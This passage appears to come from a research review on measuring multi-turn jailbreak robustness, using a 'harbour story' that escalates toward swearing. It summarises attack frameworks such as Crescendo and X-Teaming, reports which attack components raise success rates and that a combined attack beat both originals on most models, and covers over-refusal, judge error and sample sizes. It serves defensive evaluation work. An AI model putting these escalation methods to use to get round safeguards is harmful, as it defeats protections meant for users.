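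The fifth turn is harmless, so a model that learned to refuse there would block many legitimate stories to prevent a few attacks. A better training target for that turn might be a reply that includes the full quarrel in clean language, which would teach the model to continue the story within the rule. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train mainly teach refusal, so they provide little evidence about this alternative.

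### The cost to harmless fiction

On Llama 3.1 8B, *TRACE* raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts in XSTest from 5.48% to 17.23%. XSTest consists of short single messages, some of which are harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A different penalty setting lowered *TRACE*'s over-refusal rate to 12.15%, with an average multi-turn ASR of 31.3%. W-DOOR, an earlier method that also weights individual words, refused 11.75% of the harmless prompts but had an ASR of 59.3%. Attacks therefore succeeded about half as often against *TRACE* at nearly the same over-refusal rate. This is good evidence that *TRACE* did more than make the model refuse indiscriminately, at least on short prompts.

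Over-refusal could be a bigger problem in long stories, because each turn gives the model another chance to refuse by mistake. If a model wrongly refused 3% of the turns in a dark but acceptable story, and the mistakes were independent, it would interrupt 46% of 20-turn stories at least once. The actual rate can't be estimated from XSTest, because its prompts are much shorter than a story and were chosen to provoke mistakes.

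*TRACE*'s training data do little to keep the model from refusing harmless dark requests. All 400 requests in the data are harmful, and the penalty used in training limits how much the model changes but doesn't teach it which dark requests are acceptable. When the researchers replaced the penalty with 400 general instructions, both safety and ability scores got worse. However, those instructions did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as WildJailbreak does.

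Rahman and colleagues also used XSTest, which includes both harmless and harmful prompts, but they reported only one error score for each model. The score got worse by four points when they added XGuard-Train to Llama and improved by seven when they added it to Qwen. This score cannot show whether over-refusal rose, because a model could refuse more harmless prompts and more harmful ones at the same time.

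X-Boundary is a 2025 defence meant to reduce over-refusal. It separates the activations for harmful content from those for harmless requests that look similar, then disrupts only the harmful ones, much as circuit breakers do. For fiction, the model would have to learn to distinguish a quarrel that breaks the rule from one that only sounds rough.

*TRACE* included X-Boundary among its seven competitors but retrained it on the 400 single requests. This version lowered the average multi-turn ASR by about four or five points on Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3.5 9B, but raised it by one point on Llama 3.1 8B and 7.5 points on Qwen 3.6 27B. This is a weak test of the idea, because X-Boundary was designed for multi-turn attacks and its results include some of the repeated values. To find out whether it spares fiction, researchers would need to train it on pairs of long stories that differ mainly in whether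 they break the rule. For example, two harbour stories could have the same crate, injured foot and furious boatswain, but he would end up swearing in only one of them.

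## How should a held-out multi-turn test be built and read?

A held-out test measures how a model handles kinds of conversation that its safety training did not include. For gradual story escalation, the requests, the stories, the way they escalate and the writer of the user's turns should all be new to the model. The score depends on the test's rules, such as how many turns it allows and which replies count as failures. No published benchmark seems to be specific to gradual story escalation, so the evidence here comes from multi-turn tests in general.

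### What to keep out of training

Suppose a developer trains a model on hundreds of harbour stories and then tests it on more of them. If the test repeats the training requests, the model may have learned only which words to avoid. If it repeats the setting, the model may have learned to treat boatswains as a warning sign. If every training story reaches the swearing through a complaint that a draft is too polite, the model may learn to resist such complaints but still swear when a character reads an angry letter aloud. If one program wrote all the user's turns, the model may recognize that program's phrasing.

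Published studies hold out some of these but rarely all of them. *TRACE* trains only on single requests, so its tests held out every build-up, but perhaps not every harmful subject. Rahman and colleagues found that training against X-Teaming gave Qwen little protection against ActorAttack. The two attacks differ in how they build up and in which program writes the messages, so the result doesn't show which of these the model had learned to recognize. To find out, a tester could keep the plots and the order of events but have someone else write the messages. A jump in failures would mean the model had learned the first writer's style.

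All versions of a story have to go in the same set, either training or test. If a developer writes ten versions of each story and instead splits the conversations at random, with a fifth going to the test set, nearly every test conversation will have another version of its story in the training set. The chance that all nine other versions also land in the test set is about one in two million.

The developer also needs a separate set of conversations for choosing training settings. Otherwise the final score will partly reflect settings picked to suit the test.

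### Replay tests and borrowed histories

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is a replay benchmark of 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each with 3 to 10 turns. People wrote the user's side, and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM replied. The writers used seven kinds of attack, including role play and a gradual change of topic, and experts reviewed each dialogue twice.

When Cao and colleagues test a new model, they give it the stored dialogue as history, including the original model's replies. The user's messages therefore always make sense, but the tested model is continuing a conversation it did not write. In the harbour story, it would take over a boatswain written by another model.

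A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 on how well the model spots the risk, handles it and stays consistent. A dialogue's score is that of its lowest-scoring turn, and a score below 7 counts as a failure. Of the 19 models tested, Baichuan2 7B Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%, and GPT-4o had the lowest. The models' average scores by topic and ability all lie between 6.64 and 8.33, so many passes could become failures under a slightly stricter judge. Five experts checked 100 dialogues and agreed with the judge more than 80% of the time.

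In a closer look at four of the stronger models, role play was among the more effective attacks and gradual topic change was among the least effective. This result may understate how well gradual attacks work. If they work partly because a model follows its own earlier text, a conversation history written by a different model would weaken them.

*DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations with images, also sends prewritten user messages but keeps the tested model's own replies in the history. This is closer to real use, but a later user message may refer to something the model never wrote.

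In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how receiving another model's conversation history affects a model's performance on harmless tasks, such as noticing that a growing project no longer fits its deadline. They first let a simulated user react to each model, then found cases where one model passed a task and another failed it. When the failing model received the user messages from the successful conversation, it passed 45.8% of the time. When it received the whole history, including the other model's replies, it passed 62.5% of the time. When the passing model received the failed conversation instead, 54.2% of passes became failures with the user messages alone and 60.4% with the whole history. Replaying a model's own earlier conversation changed the result at most 3.6% of the time.

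Most of this did not show in the averages. In a separate comparison, the pass rate was 36.5% with the reactive user, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% with a complete stored history. A replay test can evidently produce a roughly correct average and still give the wrong result for particular models. If the same happens in safety tests, a hardened model that would have written a calm crew could fail because the replayed conversation already contained a furious one.

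### Adaptive tests and the skill of the attacker

An adaptive test avoids borrowed conversation histories, but its score depends partly on the attacker. Liao and colleagues compared several models as the simulated user and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash, which produced the most failures. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting failure rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter failures. Liao and colleagues also excluded conversations that Gemini's own safety filter cut short, and some of those may have been the most extreme.

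Chen and colleagues plan the stages of each conversation in advance, use rules to decide how the user reacts to each reply, and use a language model only to interpret the replies and word the user's messages. When they let a language model run the user's side freely, it often ended the task early or got sidetracked before the final question. With the rules in place, using a different language model on the user's side changed each tested model's pass rate by at most four percentage points.

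The same approach would suit the harbour story. The plan would require an accident, mockery, a quarrel and a complaint about the dialogue, in that order. If the tested model made the boatswain placid, the rules could make another sailor the hot-tempered one. Every model would then get the same plot without receiving messages that contradict the story it has written.

Replay is still useful for checking whether an update has changed a model, because the user's turns stay the same. Supporting a claim that a model resists gradual stories also requires adaptive tests, preferably with more than one attacker.

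### MT-JailBench

*MT-JailBench*, released in May 2026, measures how much an attack's success rate depends on the rules of the test. It divides a multi-turn attack into five components:

- The evaluation function is the judge, whose scores can also guide the attacker's next move.
- The attack strategy is the overall plan, such as a persona or an order of topics.
- Prompt generation writes the user's messages, either in advance or in response to each reply.
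- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that did not work.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, go back, start again or stop.

Researchers can replace one component while keeping the others. They can also keep the same target model, harmful requests, judge, and limits on turns, retries, restarts and total exchanges.

The main comparison ran five attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench. With the full budget, each attack used the settings from its own paper and had up to 50 exchanges. With the limited budget, every attack had at most 10 exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart. The researchers also compared each attack's original type of judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the ASR on GPT-5.

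| Attack | Full budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Full budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moves from last place to second, and FITD from second to last. Some attacks are also more sensitive to the budget and others to the judge. FITD loses little when the budget shrinks but most of its successes when other judges have to agree, while the smaller budget alone cuts ActorBreaker's success rate by more than half. Changing only the test rules could make Chain of Attack's measured success rate against GPT-5 seven times lower. On the other three target models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, Crescendo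 came first under the strictest rules and X-Teaming second.

The three-judge figures may not be closer to the truth, because requiring agreement removes false alarms but also discards real failures that even one judge misses. If each judge caught 85% of real failures and their misses were independent, all three would flag only 61% of them.

The researchers replaced Crescendo's components one at a time to see which parts of an attack matter most. Prompt generation made the largest difference. The two strongest generators, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the model's replies. Refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Using many different plans mattered less than one might expect. Running Crescendo's single plan repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording, eventually found about as many failures as X-Teaming did with a new plan each time.

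The researchers then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

This modular design suits held-out testing because a developer who trained a model on Crescendo conversations could change only the message writer, then only the flow control, and see which change brought the failures back. The message writer is probably the best one to change first, since it had the largest effect on attack success.

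### Turn limits and retries

Raising the turn limit usually raises the measured ASR. In Liao and colleagues' seven-turn test, only 16% of the failed conversations first went wrong at the model's first reply, and 44% first went wrong after the third turn. Cutting the conversations off after three turns would miss those later failures and give an average ASR of about 16%, but separate three-turn conversations gave 19.7%. A short test is therefore not equivalent to the first turns of a long one, perhaps because the simulated user presses harder when it has fewer turns.

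Retries can matter even more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries per request, but the older one was scored on a single reply. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

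They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 more elaborate attacks scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. A fair test of the harbour story should therefore give the direct request as many fresh tries as the story gets, including any retries within the story's conversation.

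### Which replies should count?

If the boatswain swears on the fourth turn and the model apologizes on the sixth, a test that scores only the last reply records a pass. *DailySafe* explicitly rejects this scoring method because a later correction does not undo earlier unsafe advice. Its judge also assesses each reply using only the information available at that point, so a later request can't turn a harmless description of the crew into a failure.

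Counting a failure on any turn is the better rule for safety, but each turn gives a fallible judge another chance to be wrong. The judge in *ATTCK-R* (2026) wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 replies that people considered harmless, or 9.6%. If its errors were independent, it would flag about 45% of harmless six-turn conversations. A comparison with single messages would then show a gap of 36 points even if the model never failed. The real effect would probably be smaller, since few judges would flag a plainly innocuous reply such as a description of dawn.

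Testers can limit this by having people check the flagged replies, or by publishing the results for each turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, reports the final turn, the average over all turns, the worst turn and a survival curve. A survival curve gives the share of conversations that have not yet failed after each turn:

$$S(t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

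Here *n*ᵢ is the number of conversations that reach turn *i* without a failure, and *d*ᵢ is the number that fail there.

The curve is useful when some conversations end early. Suppose 100 harbour stories reach the fourth turn, 10 fail there, and the attacking model refuses to continue 30 of the others. If 12 of the remaining 60 fail on the fifth turn, survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the estimated failure rate is 28%. Counting 22 failures out of 100 would give 22%, because it treats the abandoned stories as passes. The 28% estimate assumes that the abandoned stories, if continued, would have failed as often as the rest.

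Salmani and Lewis report the share of safe replies at each point in conversations that continue after a failure. Their figures can't be converted into the share of conversations that ever fail.

### Judge error

Judges can miss harmful replies as well as raise false alarms. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose models raised fewer false alarms overall but caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. All three were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better. Liao and colleagues' judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed closely with human labels.

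*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges performed only slightly better than chance on single-turn attacks. Its sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged, so it excluded easy cases such as plain refusals. The result still matters for any test with many retries, because each retry is another chance for a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack that originally had the highest success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

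Chouldechova and colleagues show how judge error affects a comparison between models. If α is the true failure rate, the expected score is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second.

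Given both error rates, a tester can work backwards from the score to the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

After correcting for the judge's error rates from *ATTCK-R*, scores of 20% and 30% correspond to true rates of about 14% and 27%. This correction works only if the error rates are the same for both models. Gao suggests multiplying the score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. That removes false alarms but does not add back the failures the judge missed.

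For gradual stories, people should check a sample of replies from every model and every kind of conversation, because a judge that is accurate on direct requests may be too lenient or too strict with fiction. The no-swearing rule is easier to judge, because a list of swear words can classify most replies, with a person checking unusual spellings and words that also have innocent meanings.

### A test with five conditions

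A tester could use the no-swearing rule to separate the explanations for the multi-turn gap. Each test item would be a scene with characters who might swear, such as dockhands, cooks or football players. The tester would try five ways of getting the same kind of swearing dialogue.

| Condition | User messages | Harbour version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | Asks plainly for dockhands' swearing |
| One-shot frame | 1 | Tells the model to play a swearing sailor |
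| Gradual story | 6 | Builds up to the quarrel, then complains that it sounds too polite |
| Unrelated story | 6 | Spends five turns on a quiet bakery, then makes the direct request |
| Condensed story | 1 | Puts the whole harbour story and the final complaint in one message |

The unrelated story should be about as long as the gradual one, counting the model's replies. The condensed version follows the M2S experiments. Chen and colleagues also merged conversations into single prompts, using harmless tasks. Models could then solve many of the tasks they had failed over several turns, so splitting the information across turns was part of what made those tasks difficult.

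The gradual and unrelated stories differ in both plot and final message, since only the unrelated one ends with an open request for swearing. In the Llama 2 experiment, naming the swear word was enough to undo the effect of the earlier turns. The tester should therefore also run the gradual story with the direct request at the end, so that the final messages match.

The table below shows how to read some likely results, where "high" means clearly more failures than "low".

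| Direct | One-shot | Gradual | Unrelated | Condensed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | Low | Low | The build-up works only when spread over separate turns |
| Low | Low | High | Low | High | The content of the build-up matters, and separate turns add little |
| Low | Low | High | High | Low | A long conversation weakens the rule, whatever the story |
| Low | High | High | Low | High | Fiction is enough, and the hardening has not worked |
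| High | High | High | High | High | The model has not learned the rule |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | The model keeps the rule, or it refuses too much |

The first pattern would suggest that the training data need real conversations, while the second would support adding long, condensed stories to single-turn training. Actual results will probably be less clear, with a moderate rise in several conditions at once. Testing whether a story works better than a gradual conversation on another subject would require a sixth condition, such as the conversation about the history of dockside slang.

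### Adding legitimate stories

A model that refuses every story about sailors would produce the results in the last row of the table. Detecting this requires a harmless version of each gradual story, with the same crew, accident and quarrel, in which the user's last message asks for a sharper argument in clean language. The other four conditions need harmless versions too.

The judge should record both whether the model refused and whether it finished the scene, because a model that agrees to continue but has everyone suddenly make peace has not done what the writer asked.

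Some refusals are also easier to recover from than others. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) measures how much new help a model gives on each turn as a user makes a harmless purpose clear. In the harbour twin, the writer could respond to a refusal by explaining that the scene must stay clean, and the tester could record whether the model continues. A model that resumes at once disrupts a novelist's work much less than one that abandons the story.

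### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose a tester runs 200 independent gradual stories on each of two models, and one fails 20% of the time and the other 30%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}} \approx 8.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The difference is therefore 10 points, with a margin of error of 8.4, so the plausible range is 1.6 to 18.4 points. The second model is probably worse, but the gap could be small or large. With 50 stories per model, the margin would be 16.9 points, and the same result would not show which model was safer. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 570 stories per model.

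Even a test with 200 stories per model would often miss a real difference of this size. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the observed gap would exceed the margin of error in only about 64% of tests. Raising that to 80% would take about 290 stories per model.

Comparisons between conditions on a single model can be more precise, because the same items appear in each condition. Suppose 30 of 200 items fail only as gradual stories, 10 fail only as condensed stories and 30 fail both ways. The rates are again 30% and 20%, but the margin of error on the difference is now 6.0 points, since items with the same result in both conditions cancel out.

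The conversations also have to be independent. Running 20 stories ten times each gives 200 conversations but much less information than 200 different stories would. If the correlation between runs of the same story were 0.3, the 8.4-point margin would grow to about 16. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request, but they used only two requests, so their results can't show how the models would handle others.

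Five conditions allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a tester who looks at all of them will sometimes find a difference by chance. It is better to choose the main comparisons in advance. For this topic, there are three, which compare the gradual story with the one-shot frame, the unrelated story and the condensed story.

A model that never swears in 200 independent stories could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.5%.

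None of these margins include judge error. With 200 conversations per model, the 14-point gap between the two equally safe models that scored 46% and 60% would exceed the 9.7-point margin, so one would wrongly appear safer. Running more conversations would make this wrong result look more certain, because it would shrink the margin without correcting the judge error.
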